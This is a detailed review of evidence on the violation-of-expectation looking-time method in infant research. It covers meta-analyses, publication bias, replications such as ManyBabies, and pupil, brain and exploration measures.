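The standardized violation-of-expectation (VoE) effect was 0.290 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.208 to 0.372), and the novelty effect was 0.239 (0.109 to 0.369). The two did not differ significantly. Ratios of looking times described both effects better than differences in seconds did. Infants looked about 1.25 times as long at the unexpected event as at the expected one, so they might look for 5 seconds rather than 4 in a study with short looks, and 25 seconds rather than 20 in a study with long looks.

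The VoE effect was positive in 62 of the 76 studies, whereas about 38 would be positive if there were no effect and no selective reporting. The novelty effect, which almost nobody disputes, was positive in only 49. These pooled data count against earlier claims by some critics that VoE effects are mostly noise, or that they go in either direction and researchers explain them afterwards.

### Missing studies

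A meta-analysis will overestimate an effect if researchers or journals hold back small studies that find nothing. One way to check for this is to plot each study's effect against its precision. Imprecise studies scatter widely, but without bias they should scatter equally on both sides of the average. Kunin and colleagues applied Egger's test, which measures asymmetry in this plot, and found asymmetry for the VoE effect but not for the novelty effect. Selective publication would produce this pattern, because the original researchers wanted to find a VoE effect and had no stake in the novelty effect, which they measured only incidentally.

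Lopsidedness can have other causes, such as researchers using fewer infants when they expect a large effect. Kunin and colleagues also fitted selection models, which test whether significant results are more common than they should be, and found no clear sign of bias in either effect.

They then corrected the VoE effect in two ways. Trim-and-fill estimates how many studies are missing from the sparser side of the plot and adds mirror images of studies on the other side. This reduced the effect to 0.166, while the selection model gave 0.228. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, so publication bias of the kind these methods can detect may explain up to two-fifths of the effect, but not all of it.

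Neither method corrects for data that the meta-analysts could not get. Of the 201 reports they read in full, they excluded 106 because the necessary figures were not available. The papers without these figures include the crossed-design study by Bogartz and colleagues and Schilling's study of four-month-olds, two of the main sources of evidence for a familiarity preference with the rotating screen. Baillargeon's screen studies from 1985 and 1987 are also missing from the meta-analysis. The pooled average therefore does not settle the argument over the screen, and the absence of the familiarity results probably makes infants' behaviour look more uniform than it is.

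### Whether surprise is just more novelty

If infants respond only to perceptual novelty, as critics suspected, the novelty effect and the VoE effect in a VoE study measure the same response, and whatever strengthens the first should also strengthen the second.

Kunin and colleagues found that different factors predicted the sizes of the novelty effect and the violation-of-expectation (VoE) effect. The novelty effect was about 4.6 seconds larger in studies that used habituation than in those that used familiarization, while the VoE effect differed by only 0.2 seconds. The VoE effect was smaller in studies of older infants, whereas the novelty effect did not change reliably with age. The VoE effect also did not clearly differ between studies in which the two test events were equally new and studies in which the expected event was newer.

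Comparisons between studies are hard to interpret because studies differ in many ways. The effect of age, for instance, may only reflect that researchers design simpler experiments for younger babies. Data from individual infants are more informative. In familiarization studies with 603 infants, those who would have met the standard habituation criterion showed a much larger novelty effect than the rest, but almost exactly the same VoE effect.

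This bears on the familiarity explanation of the rotating screen. If incomplete habituation generally produced longer looking at unexpected events, infants who had not habituated should show a larger VoE effect. They did not, though some doubt remains. Given the margin of error, the two groups' effects could differ by about 15 per cent of looking time, compared with about 25 per cent for the whole VoE effect. The pool also includes many experiments in which the unexpected event was no more familiar than the expected one, so a familiarity preference would make little difference in them.

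The same data weaken Baillargeon's 1987 finding that, among her youngest infants, only the fast habituators looked longer at the impossible event. Among 499 infants in the pooled habituation studies, the number of trials an infant needed to habituate did not predict the VoE effect. The difference she found may be real for very young babies watching a screen, but it is not a general feature of VoE studies.

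So the VoE effect is probably not just another instance of the novelty effect. It could still come from some other visible feature of the unexpected events, such as the larger movement of the screen in the impossible event. Pooling studies does not remove a confound that many of them share. It also does not show what infants represent when they look longer, which experimenters still need control conditions to determine.

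### What an effect of 0.29 means for a single look

Suppose someone knew only how long one baby had looked at one event, and wanted to use this to decide whether something unexpected had happened. If looking times follow bell curves with the same spread for both kinds of event, the chance that a random look at an unexpected event outlasts a random look at an expected one is

P(unexpected look is longer) = Φ(d ÷ √2)

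Here d is the standardized difference and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent looks varies more than either look alone. With d = 0.29, the value in brackets is 0.205 and the probability is 58 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The calculation depends on what d measures. Kunin and colleagues standardized the effect using the average and variance of looking times for each kind of trial, apparently without the correlation between one infant's two looks, so the unit appears to be the spread of looking times across infants. Dividing 2.1 seconds by 0.29 gives a spread of about 7.3 seconds, which is plausible for looks of this kind. The unit could instead be the spread of the difference within each infant, but even then, only about 61 per cent of infants would look longer at the unexpected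 event.

Real looking times are also skewed by a few very long looks, and their logarithms fit a bell curve better than the times themselves. Using logarithms hardly changes the probability, which is again about 58 per cent for a ratio of 1.25 and an illustrative standard deviation of 0.75 for the natural logarithms.

Looking time, used as an alarm, therefore has an area under the ROC curve of about 0.58. The table shows the results for a fixed threshold at which 5 per cent of expected events raise a false alarm. The last column gives the number of infants an experiment needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average difference, assuming each infant sees both events once and an infant's two looking times have a correlation of 0.5.

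| Estimate of the VoE effect | Chance that the unexpected look is longer | Violations caught at 5% false alarms | Infants needed to detect the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, 0.290 | 58% | 9% | about 95 |
| Selection model, 0.228 | 56% | 8% | about 150 |
| Trim-and-fill, 0.166 | 55% | 7% | about 290 |

An alarm with these figures would miss more than 90 per cent of violations. Looking time can reveal what a group of infants expects on average, but it is a poor way to detect a single violation. The 58 per cent measures how well an observer can read surprise from one look, not how often infants notice violations. A baby might notice every violation and still look away early because of hunger, or keep staring at an ordinary event because of a bright colour.

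The last column also helps explain why individual studies often disagree. The 76 studies averaged 25 infants each. If the true effect were 0.29 everywhere, a study of that size that measured each infant's looking once per event would find a significant difference less than a third of the time. Averaging several looks from each infant raises that chance, and some displays surely produce larger effects than others. Even so, one failed replication with a couple of dozen infants is weak evidence that an effect is absent, and one success is a poor guide to the effect's size.

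### Can babies add?

Research on infant arithmetic shows how hard it is to interpret a body of such studies. In 1992 Wynn put a Mickey Mouse doll on a small stage in front of five-month-olds, raised a screen to hide it and added a second doll behind the screen. The screen then dropped to show either one doll or two. Other infants started with two dolls and saw a hand take one away. Infants looked relatively longer at the wrong answer, which was one doll after the addition and two after the subtraction. Wynn concluded that humans are born able to do simple arithmetic.

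The design rules out a preference for more dolls, because two dolls were the right answer for one group and the wrong answer for the other. But in both groups the wrong answer matched the number of dolls on stage at the start, so a preference for familiar displays would have produced the same result. Wynn therefore ran another addition experiment in which the screen dropped to show two dolls or three. Neither display matched the single doll at the start. Infants looked longer at three dolls, but they may have done so because three dolls give a baby more to look at than two.

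Wakeley, Rivera and Langer, who had also challenged the rotating-screen result, reported three computerized versions in 2000, with 22, 22 and 24 infants. One used a new problem, taking one object away from three. Infants showed no significant preference for the wrong answer in any version, and in one the small difference favored the correct answer.

The meta-analysis *Babies and Math* (Christodoulou, Lac and Moore, 2017) combined 12 studies with 26 separate groups and 550 infants. The average effect size was 0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.19 to 0.48, and infants in 22 of the 26 groups looked longer at the wrong answer. The result did not depend clearly on whether infants first had familiarization trials. This is some evidence against the explanation that infants simply preferred the familiar opening display, because extra exposure should have weakened that preference.

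The evidence on publication bias was much less reassuring. Christodoulou and colleagues used five methods, and the results ranged from little bias to enough that it could explain the whole effect. Trim-and-fill reduced the effect to 0.24. PEESE, which extrapolates from the trend across sample sizes to estimate what a study with almost no sampling error would find, reduced it to about 0.01.

This low figure reflects a difference between small and large samples. The six groups with ten infants or fewer have an average effect of 0.60, with individual results ranging from −0.33 to 1.58. The eight groups with more than 30 infants average 0.20. Selective publication would produce this pattern, since a tiny study can reach significance only if its effect happens to be very large. However, some of the larger studies used altered procedures to test rival explanations, which may have weakened the effect.

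Christodoulou and colleagues pointed out that PEESE penalizes small samples severely and works poorly with few studies. They concluded that bias was probably moderate and the true effect positive. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack disagreed in 2019, in Replication Index's *Baby Einstein*. He mainly objected to how the meta-analysis had counted results. McCrink and Wynn, for example, had published a significant interaction between the type of problem and the number of objects shown (p = 0.016). The meta-analysis split this into addition, which was significant, and subtraction, which was not. The split added a non-significant result that had not hindered publication, which made the literature seem less selective than it was.

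Schimmack examined the main test behind each paper's conclusion and found that 11 of the 14 were significant. He estimated that these tests had an average power of 57 per cent, where power is the chance that a study finds a significant result if the effect is real. At that power, about eight significant results would be typical. Getting 11 is not very surprising (p = 0.08), but estimates based on published significant results overstate power. His adjusted estimate was 35 per cent, which makes 11 significant results very unlikely (p = 0.001). He also estimated that if the 11 successful tests were repeated exactly, only 15 per cent of them, or about two, would succeed again.

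His point about counting is convincing, because selection acts on a paper's main result and a test for selection should use that result. The 15 per cent figure is much less reliable. It comes from 11 results, and its confidence interval includes 5 per cent, the rate expected if all of them were false positives. On balance, the published studies do not settle whether the effect exists. Even a reliable effect would not show that infants can do arithmetic, since they might keep track of each hidden doll and notice when one is missing or extra.

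The meta-analysis also compared live and computer displays, which matters for later replications. Live puppet shows produced an average effect of 0.39, and computer displays produced 0.22, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two was not significant either, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, infants may follow live events better, although they looked at both kinds of display for about the same time. Or the puppeteers, who had to know which outcome they were staging, may have unintentionally influenced the infants. Computer displays remove that influence but may also make the event less convincing.

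### False beliefs

VoE studies have also led to large claims about how early children understand other minds. Children usually cannot correctly answer questions about false beliefs until about age four. In 2005 Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds already expect people to act on false beliefs. In their experiment, a person put a toy watermelon in one of two boxes, and the toy moved to the other box while she was out of sight. Infants looked longer if she then reached for the box that held the toy than if she reached for the box where she had left it.

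Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, tried to build on this result with infants aged 17 to 20 months. They used a toy tomato, and each infant saw both kinds of reach. Forty-three infants looked for an average of 18.3 seconds when the person reached for the tomato's real location and 21.0 seconds when she reached where she had left it. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

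Almost a quarter of the looks had reached the 30-second limit, which could hide a difference. Powell and colleagues therefore raised the limit to 60 seconds and made other changes that Onishi and Baillargeon had suggested. They replaced a curtain with doors to make it clearer that the person could not see the tomato move, and a second experimenter moved the tomato by hand so that it no longer seemed to move by itself. Seventy-nine infants still showed no effect, with average looks of 16.5 and 18.1 seconds.

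These were not direct replications, because the original experiment showed each infant only one kind of reach and differed in several smaller ways. Powell and colleagues' group of 43 still had a 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, which they estimated at 1.4 standard deviations, nearly five times the average in Kunin's meta-analysis. Either the effect depends on details of the original procedure or it is much smaller than the 2005 result suggested.

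Infants who look equally at both reaches may still understand that the person does not know where the tomato is. That alone would give them no reason to expect her to reach for one box rather than the other. Powell and colleagues favour this explanation, and other tasks in the same paper support it. In one, sixteen two-year-olds more often told or showed an experimenter where a toy was when he had not seen it moved than when he had. The looking-time tasks had no condition in which the person knew where the tomato was, so on their own they cannot rule out that the infants looked equally because they had lost track of the events.

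Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, offers a different defence of early understanding. Even adults have little reason to care where a stranger thinks an object is, so toddlers may show more understanding when beliefs matter socially. For example, throwing away a bag with someone's lunch in it is cruel if the person throwing it away knows the lunch is inside, but an honest mistake if they think the bag is empty. This may explain why toddlers fail some tasks, but it does not fit well with Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), who found a very large effect using a stranger's belief about an object's location.

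Grazzani, Conte and Datteri (2026), in *False Belief Attribution in Toddlers*, found another null result in 50 toddlers aged 20 to 24 months. Their task involved a false belief about what an object is, and looking times did not differ between true and false beliefs in the way that early understanding would predict. The task was new and is probably harder than following where a toy has gone, so the result is weak evidence on whether the 2005 finding can be repeated.

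### Many laboratories, one protocol

A meta-analysis cannot include studies that nobody reported. A multi-laboratory replication largely avoids this problem, because the laboratories agree on the procedure and analysis in advance and publish the result whatever it is. In infant research, most such projects come from ManyBabies, an international network. Its ManyBabies 5 project tested the supposed shift from familiarity to novelty preferences.

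ManyBabies 2 grew out of the dispute over early understanding of minds. Researchers had studied this understanding with both looking time and anticipatory looking, which records where a child looks before someone acts. A child who knows that a person falsely believes a toy is in the left-hand box should look at that box before the person reaches it. Anticipatory looking requires the child to make a prediction and move their eyes before the person acts, whereas in a VoE study the child can work out that something is wrong after it has happened.

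There were already doubts about anticipatory looking. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) repeated an influential experiment with 160 two-year-olds. Only about half of them looked to the correct side, even when they did not need to consider anyone's beliefs. The researchers, two of whom had worked on the original study, concluded that the procedure does not reliably get toddlers to predict actions, so it cannot test what they understand about beliefs.

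ManyBabies 2 therefore began with a simpler question, whether people anticipate someone's actions differently depending on whether that person knows where an object is. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, showed films of one animated character chasing another. The fleeing character went through a forked tunnel and hid in one of two boxes, one at each exit. The chaser either watched this or was behind a door. The chaser then entered the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers measured which exit the viewer looked at.

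Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports that the analysis covered 703 adults from 34 laboratories and 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, from 37. Adults' gaze clearly depended on whether the chaser had seen the hiding place, but toddlers' gaze did not show the predicted difference. The project brought together people on both sides of the dispute, including Baillargeon, which makes it harder to blame the result on a sceptical team running the experiment badly.

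The result is still hard to interpret. In pilot studies, toddlers anticipated where the chaser would come out when they only had to consider its goal, so they could follow this kind of film. The researchers also excluded more than a third of the toddlers they tested. Two-year-olds in Powell's helping task responded to whether an adult knew where a toy was, although that group was tiny. Toddlers may understand ignorance well enough to help someone but not use that understanding quickly enough to guide where they look. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the task fails to bring it out.

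ManyBabies 4 concerned early moral judgement. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it back down. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) tested this with 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories, measuring preference by which character each infant reached for. It did not reproduce the preference for the helper.

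Infants in ManyBabies 4 watched a video with digital characters, whereas earlier experimenters had used live puppets. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* suggests that this may have changed how the infants engaged with what they saw, and notes that several earlier replications had succeeded. The same question about format arose with infant arithmetic and with the animated versions of the rotating screen. A good way to answer it would be to compare live and filmed versions in the same laboratories, with puppeteers who do not know the hypothesis. Until someone does, a null result from a filmed version could mean either that the original effect never existed or that the film did not convey the event well enough.

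*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of ManyBabies projects and reports that some findings replicated well and others did not. It also concludes that larger samples alone cannot fix the limitations of the methods. Testing a thousand infants gives a precise average for one display and one measure, but that average is uninformative if the display is confusing or the measure is insensitive.

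ManyBabies 2 and ManyBabies 4 are only indirect evidence about VoE studies. ManyBabies 2 measured looking before an event, and ManyBabies 4 measured reaching. Neither tested whether infants look longer when an object floats or passes through a wall. Their results therefore do not contradict Kunin's meta-analysis, which covered simpler expectations about objects and goals and included no false-belief tasks. The meta-analysis does include new replications of classic experiments on solidity and support. These are useful checks on old findings, but because members of Kunin's team ran them, they cannot show how much the effect varies between laboratories.

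## Pupils, brain signals and exploration

Larger samples make an average looking time more precise, but they cannot show why infants look longer. If a broken expectation is the reason, it should also have other effects, for example on the baby's pupils, brain activity or later play. Supporters of the violation-of-expectation (VoE) method say that it does, and this is now their main argument against critics who want to abandon the method.

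### The case for abandoning the method

In *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, Paulus (2022) ranks looking-time methods by how much researchers must assume to interpret the results. If a newborn looks longer at its mother's face than at a stranger's, the researcher concludes only that the baby can tell them apart and prefers one. Habituation studies add assumptions about memory. In a VoE study, the researcher must also assume that the infant follows the event as the researcher does, notices the relevant feature and finds the outcome surprising for the intended reason.

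Paulus, following a 2014 analysis by Tafreshi, Thompson and Racine, considers two links in this chain especially weak. The first is the link from looking to surprise, because people also stare out of fear, desire or disgust, and can be surprised without staring. The second is the link from surprise to knowledge, because an infant's surprise does not reveal which piece of knowledge was behind it. In ordinary life we can ask people why they are staring, or see what they do next, but a looking time lacks that context.

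The problem is worse in more complex scenes. In Onishi and Baillargeon's false-belief experiment, boxes and a toy watermelon slice moved by themselves, and the person twice reached into a box without taking anything out. The interpretation assumes that infants took the reaching for a search and were not distracted by the moving objects. Low and Edwards (2018) showed adults three scenarios from infant false-belief studies, and the adults found only one plausible.

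Paulus also points out that many of the claimed abilities have no counterpart in everyday behaviour. Researchers credit infants with understanding social dominance, for example, but infants do not form groups with hierarchies. Some children several years older fail tests of the same knowledge when they have to search for an object or answer a question. Defenders of the method reply that searching and answering demand extra skills. Paulus objects that they could use this reply to explain away any disagreement between measures, so nothing could count against the method.

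### The reply

Stahl and Kibbe defended the method the same year in *Great expectations*. They accept that infants look longer for many reasons and that some published effects may not be real. But like Baillargeon, they prefer one explanation for all the experiments to a separate perceptual one for each. They also cite experiments that keep the visual change but remove its meaning. Kibbe and Leslie (2019) found that six-month-olds looked longer when a hidden doll's face had turned into a ball, or a hidden ball into a face. The infants did not look longer when the face was upside down, although it differed visually from the ball about as much as the upright face did.

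Stahl and Kibbe rely most on the agreement between looking time and other measures. Margoni and colleagues propose that infants detect a violation, go on processing it and sometimes find an explanation. In their account, pupil size and electrical brain activity mainly reflect detection, while total looking time and exploration reflect the later processing. A baby could therefore detect a violation without looking at it for long. This account is plausible, but it also makes disagreements between measures easier to explain away, as Paulus complained.

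Agreement between measures is most informative when they would be wrong for different reasons. A second measure cannot correct a flaw in the event the infants see. For example, if infants in Wynn's arithmetic task simply preferred the familiar display, that preference could affect their brain activity as easily as their looking time.

### Pupil size

Pupils widen in dim light, but they also widen slightly with surprise and mental effort. An eye-tracker measures them many times a second, so it can show how soon after an event the response begins.

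In *Pupillometric VoE paradigm*, Pätzold and Liszkowski (2020) removed the visual differences between expected and unexpected outcomes. They showed 19 infants aged 18 months a toy that moved into an open door frame and either stopped there or continued out of sight. The door closed for two seconds and then opened on either the toy or an empty space. An empty space was surprising only if the toy had stopped in the frame, so the same final picture could be expected or unexpected. The infants' pupils were wider when the empty space was unexpected (p = 0.005). Their pupils did not react when a toy appeared in a frame that should have been empty, so the measure detected only one of the two kinds of violation.

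Ten-month-olds showed no effect in the same task. Pätzold and Liszkowski suggest that infants of this age do not automatically keep a hidden object in mind. But much younger infants appear to do so in looking-time studies, and pupil size may instead be a poor measure at ten months.

In 2012, Sirois and Jackson used the rotating screen to measure looking time and pupil responses in 10-month-olds. According to Pätzold and Liszkowski, the infants looked longer at the impossible event, but in general they also looked longer at 180-degree swings and at events with a box. Their pupils showed no particular response to the impossible event. Sirois and Jackson did not test older children, which could have shown whether pupils respond to this display at all. Stahl and Kibbe list the experiment among replications whose displays differed from the originals in crucial ways.

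Age alone does not explain the mixed results. Margoni and colleagues describe an experiment in which six-month-olds watched someone spoon food onto the back of another person's hand. The infants' pupils widened more when the path to that person's mouth was clear than when a barrier blocked it.

Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, ran the broadest test. They showed 9- to 10-month-olds sequences of three still pictures. The first two set up an expectation, and the third met or broke it. The sequences covered human actions, number, solidity, and whether objects hold together. The researchers measured the pupils between 2 and 3.5 seconds after the last picture appeared, an interval they chose by inspecting the data and following earlier studies. Their main analysis, planned in advance, showed no difference between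 expected and unexpected outcomes (F(1,20) = 0.006, p = 0.94). Looking times over the five seconds of the last picture did not differ either.

Only 21 of the 65 infants Michel and colleagues tested provided enough data, fewer than the planned 30, so the study could easily have missed a small effect. To check whether the result depended on how they processed the data, they ran 3,058 different analyses. Pupils were significantly wider for unexpected outcomes in 200 of these and for expected outcomes in 5. When they randomly shuffled the labels "expected" and "unexpected", an average of 151 analyses were significant, about the 5 per cent expected by chance. The real total of 205 is somewhat higher (p = 0.034), so there may be an effect, but it is probably tiny.

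The pictures themselves were not obviously at fault. In a partly overlapping group of infants, they had produced a clear difference in brain activity.

### Brain signals

Researchers can record an infant's brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. In the companion study to Michel's, Köster and colleagues (2021) found that a rhythm of 4 to 5 cycles per second was stronger after unexpected pictures in all four kinds of sequence. This is better evidence than an effect in a single task, because a visual feature that happens to mark the wrong answer in a number problem is unlikely to mark the unexpected outcome in the other three kinds of sequence.

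The brain study that defenders of the method cite most prominently is weaker evidence. In 2006 Berger, Tzur and Posner showed seven-month-olds videos based on Wynn's arithmetic task. Between 330 and 530 milliseconds after the screen dropped, activity over the front of the head was more negative for wrong answers than for right ones. Adults show a similar signal when they detect an error. However, Margoni and colleagues report that the analysis covered only infants who had looked longer at the wrong answers overall. The study therefore shows that long looking and the brain signal can occur together, but not how often the signal appears in infants who do not look longer. The wrong answers may also have been the more familiar ones, because the task was based on Wynn's.

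An experiment by Parise and Csibra (2012) avoids that problem. Nine-month-olds heard their mother name an object hidden behind a screen, which then dropped to reveal either that object or a different one. The wrong object produced a larger N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a stimulus and, in adults, marks a mismatch in meaning. Whether an object was wrong depended only on the word the infant had just heard.

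In *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants*, 12-month-olds' early brain responses were stronger for expected events, while their later responses were stronger for unexpected ones. Measuring only the early part of the response would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about which events produce a stronger response than measuring only the later part.

*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* reports two experiments that scanned the brains of 17 and then 32 adults to find which regions respond to violations. The adults watched events modelled on infant studies. In the unexpected events, for example, one solid object passed through another, or a character took a needlessly long route to a goal. The brain areas that first process what the eyes see did not respond more to the unexpected events, although they did respond to displays that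 were visually new. This suggests that people were not reacting only to unusual visual features.

Parts of the frontal and parietal cortex that are active in many demanding tasks responded more to both physical and psychological violations. The left supramarginal gyrus, which is involved in predicting how objects will move, responded more only to physical violations. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for motion, brightness and other visual features. Adults therefore seem to respond to both kinds of violation with general attention, and to physical violations with an additional response specific to physical prediction.

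The evidence for the general attention response is weaker than its p-values of 0.003 and 0.024 in the larger experiment suggest. The corresponding Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect versus no effect, were about 1.4 and 0.2. The first is close to neutral, and the second favours no effect. The responses also faded with repetition, so the researchers analysed only the early part of each session. Adults can also recognise a trick and think about how it works, so their brain responses may not show why a five-month-old keeps looking.

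### Glances at a parent

Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, looked for a behaviour that infants show in response to violations but not to novelty. They habituated 20 six-month-olds to a video of a hand placing a toy, either a hedgehog or a snail, behind a screen that then dropped to reveal it. At test, the screen dropped to reveal the other toy for all the infants. Half had seen the hand hide that toy, so the outcome was new but possible. The rest had seen the hand hide the familiar toy, which made the outcome impossible as well as new.

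Glances at the parent, who sat slightly behind and to one side, distinguished a violation from a novelty, whereas total looking rose by about as much in both groups. Infants who saw the toy switch glanced at the parent 1.88 times on average in the first test trial, up from 0.38 at the end of habituation. The other group averaged 1.1 glances and showed no significant rise.

Dunn and Bremner go too far in concluding that these glances are an unambiguous measure of a broken expectation, because the new toy was not equally new to both groups when the counting began. Infants in the novelty group had already seen it in the hand, while those in the switch group saw it for the first time when the screen dropped. Infants might glance at a parent because something new has suddenly appeared. Each group also had just ten infants, and the difference was clear only in the first of three test trials. A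 better control would let every infant see both toys just before the hand hid one.

### Where infants look

An infant can look at two events for equally long but concentrate on different parts of them. Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016), in *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, showed 19 infants aged 8 to 11 months three boxes of table-tennis balls. One box had no red balls, one had half red balls, and one had only red balls. A woman then appeared to draw a red ball from one of the boxes and placed it in a small container beside that box. For some infants, yellow replaced red. The boxes were covered when the researchers measured looking, so the infants had to remember what was inside.

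Infants' total looking time was almost identical for the impossible, even-chance and certain draws (F(2,36) = 0.015, p = 0.99). But an eye-tracker showed that after the impossible draw, they looked longer at the ball and its box than at the other boxes. This preference was less reliable after the even-chance draw and not significant after the certain one.

The result suggests that total looking can miss a response to a violation, but it is less secure than it first appears. The main statistical test showed that infants looked at different boxes depending on which one the woman had used. They would do that even if they just looked at the box she had used last. To show that the impossible draw attracted more attention, Yeung and colleagues needed to compare looking at the chosen box directly across the three kinds of draw. Finding a significant preference after one kind of draw and a non-significant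 one after another does not show that the preferences differ.

### Exploration after a violation

Watching how a baby explores an object gives researchers more to interpret than measuring how long the baby looks at it. In 2015 Stahl and Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that appeared to pass through a wall or float in midair. Other infants saw a matched event in which the toy behaved normally. All the infants could then play with that toy and a new one. Babies usually prefer a new toy, but those who had seen a seemingly impossible event spent more time exploring the toy involved. *Dogs' expectations about occlusion events* describes another such event from the same research, in which an object disappeared behind one screen and reappeared from behind another.

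The infants' actions also matched the property that had seemed to fail. Those who had seen a toy pass through a wall were more likely to bang it, while those who had seen a toy float were more likely to drop it. Excitement alone might make babies handle everything more, but it would not obviously lead them to bang one toy and drop the other. This pattern is the best answer so far to Paulus's objection that surprise does not reveal which expectation was broken.

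Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, also mention the possibility that the babies were trying to make the strange event happen again. If so, the babies would still have registered what was strange about it, but may not have been looking for a cause.

Zhang and Wang (2019) found a similar response to a physically possible event. According to Margoni and colleagues, 7.5-month-olds saw a box balanced on a narrow support under its middle third, which breaks the crude rule that infants seem to follow at that age. The infants explored this box more than another one and spent more time lifting and dropping it. Surprise can therefore lead infants to run a sensible test even when their expectation is wrong.

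### The effect of an explanation

Perez and Feigenson tested whether infants stop exploring once they have an explanation. Their first experiment repeated the wall event with 46 infants about 11 months old. A toy rolled down a ramp and behind a screen, with the top of a red wall visible above the screen. When the experimenter removed the screen, the toy was either in front of the wall or beyond it. She then turned the wall round to show that it was solid, and gave the infants the toy and a new one for 30 seconds.

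Infants who had seen the toy beyond the wall played with it for an average of 3.8 seconds longer than with the new toy. The others divided their time almost equally, with a difference of 0.1 seconds (p = 0.03 for the comparison between groups). If these preferences follow bell curves, a randomly chosen infant from the surprised group would show a stronger preference for the old toy than one from the other group about 68 per cent of the time. Looking time in the same experiment separated the groups slightly better, at about 74 per cent. Both figures are well above the 58 per cent implied by the pooled looking-time studies, but they come from one small experiment and may be too high. Exploration gives more information than looking time about what surprised a baby, but it is not clearly better for detecting whether the baby was surprised.

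In the second experiment, 20 new infants saw the toy end up beyond the wall, but this time the wall turned out to have a large hole. They played with the old toy for 1.6 seconds less than with the new one. A third experiment repeated the procedure with another 20 infants, who played with the old toy for 0.1 seconds less. Preference for the old toy was lower than among the surprised infants in the first experiment, and the difference was significant for the second experiment (p = 0.02) and borderline for the third (p = 0.05).

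The two results are not fully independent, because both use the same 24 surprised infants for comparison. If those infants were unusually keen on the old toy, both comparisons would exaggerate the effect of the explanation. The hole might also have distracted infants from what they had just seen, but they looked at the wall with the hole for no longer than others had looked at the solid wall. Among the 40 infants who saw the hole, those who looked at the wall longer also played less with the old toy, whereas looking time at a solid wall did not predict play. A wall with a hole too small for the toy would be a more direct control, since it would look just as odd without explaining anything.

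Earlier results also give some reason for caution. Wang and Goldman (2016) found that 12-month-olds could revise their expectations using information they received before a surprising event, but apparently not when they received the same information afterwards. Perez and Feigenson's infants seem to have used information they received afterwards, perhaps because a hole in a wall is an unusually simple explanation.

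Independent evidence for surprise-driven exploration is encouraging but limited. Feigenson took part in both the 2015 study and the 2022 experiments, so the 2022 repeat of the basic effect is not independent. Sim and Xu (2017) tested a different kind of event by showing 13-month-olds two boxes of balls in many colours. An experimenter drew an apparently random sample from each box, and one sample was all the same colour. The infants later spent more time touching and reaching into the box that had produced this unlikely sample. This result supports the general claim, but it does not test whether infants bang a toy that seemed to pass through a wall and drop one that seemed to float. That finding most needs an exact replication by another laboratory, because it is the one that links a baby's response to a particular expectation.

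### Learning from a violation

In Stahl and Feigenson's 2015 study, infants also learned more readily about a toy, such as that it squeaked when shaken, if it had behaved unexpectedly. According to Stahl and Kibbe, follow-up experiments ruled out novelty and general arousal as explanations for the better learning.

Baillargeon and DeJong (2017) tested whether infants can correct the expectation itself. At 11 months, infants typically expect a box to stay up if at least half of its base has support, even when most of the box hangs over the edge. Margoni and colleagues report that infants first saw three lopsided boxes that fell when only the smaller end was on a platform and stayed up when the larger end was. They then looked longer at a new L-shaped box that stayed up with only its smaller end on the platform. They had apparently learned to consider the whole box, which infants usually do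 at about 13 months. Other infants saw the outcomes reversed, with boxes falling when the larger end had support, and did not learn this pattern. Infants seem to revise an expectation more easily when the new rule makes physical sense to them.

Infants who repeatedly see something they can't explain may stop reacting to further changes. Newcombe and colleagues (2005) showed five-month-olds an object being buried at one place in a sandbox and dug up at another, five times in a row. The infants then looked equally long whether the object was dug up at the impossible place again or where it had been buried. Infants who had always seen the object dug up where it was buried looked longer when it was dug up elsewhere. Margoni and colleagues suggest that the first group had either discarded what they saw or stopped forming expectations about the sandbox.

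## Mathematical models of how long infants look

The infants in the sandbox experiment may have stopped reacting because they no longer expected to learn anything by watching. Several models of infant attention similarly start from the idea that babies keep looking while there is something left to learn. On this view, a surprising event holds a baby's attention partly because the baby can learn from it, and an equally surprising event may not hold it for long if there is nothing to learn from it.

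### Hunter and Ames's model

In 1988 the psychologists Hunter and Ames proposed that looking depends on how much of a display the infant has already encoded, or taken into memory. A baby who has partly encoded a picture prefers to keep looking at it, then prefers something new once the encoding is complete. This switch comes sooner in older infants and later when the task is harder. The theory underlies the familiarity preference that Bogartz and colleagues used to explain the rotating-screen results.

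The model has no measure of how much an infant has left to encode, so researchers often use it to explain unexpected results. *No evidence for familiarity preferences after limited exposure to visual concepts* (Raz, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 2009 rule-learning study by Johnson and colleagues. Eight-month-olds preferred novelty in one condition, 11-month-olds preferred familiarity in three, and infants showed no significant preference in four others. Since older infants should switch to novelty first, Johnson and colleagues suggested that some of the rules were more complex than others. That may be true, but they had no independent measure of complexity to test it.

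This flexibility makes the direction of an effect hard to interpret. As with the rotating screen, longer looking at an impossible event may reflect surprise or unfinished encoding. If infants look longer at the ordinary event instead, a researcher can conclude that they lack the expectation, or that a familiarity preference hid their surprise. When there is no real effect, accepting either direction also doubles the chance of a false finding, from 2.5 to 5 per cent in a standard two-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

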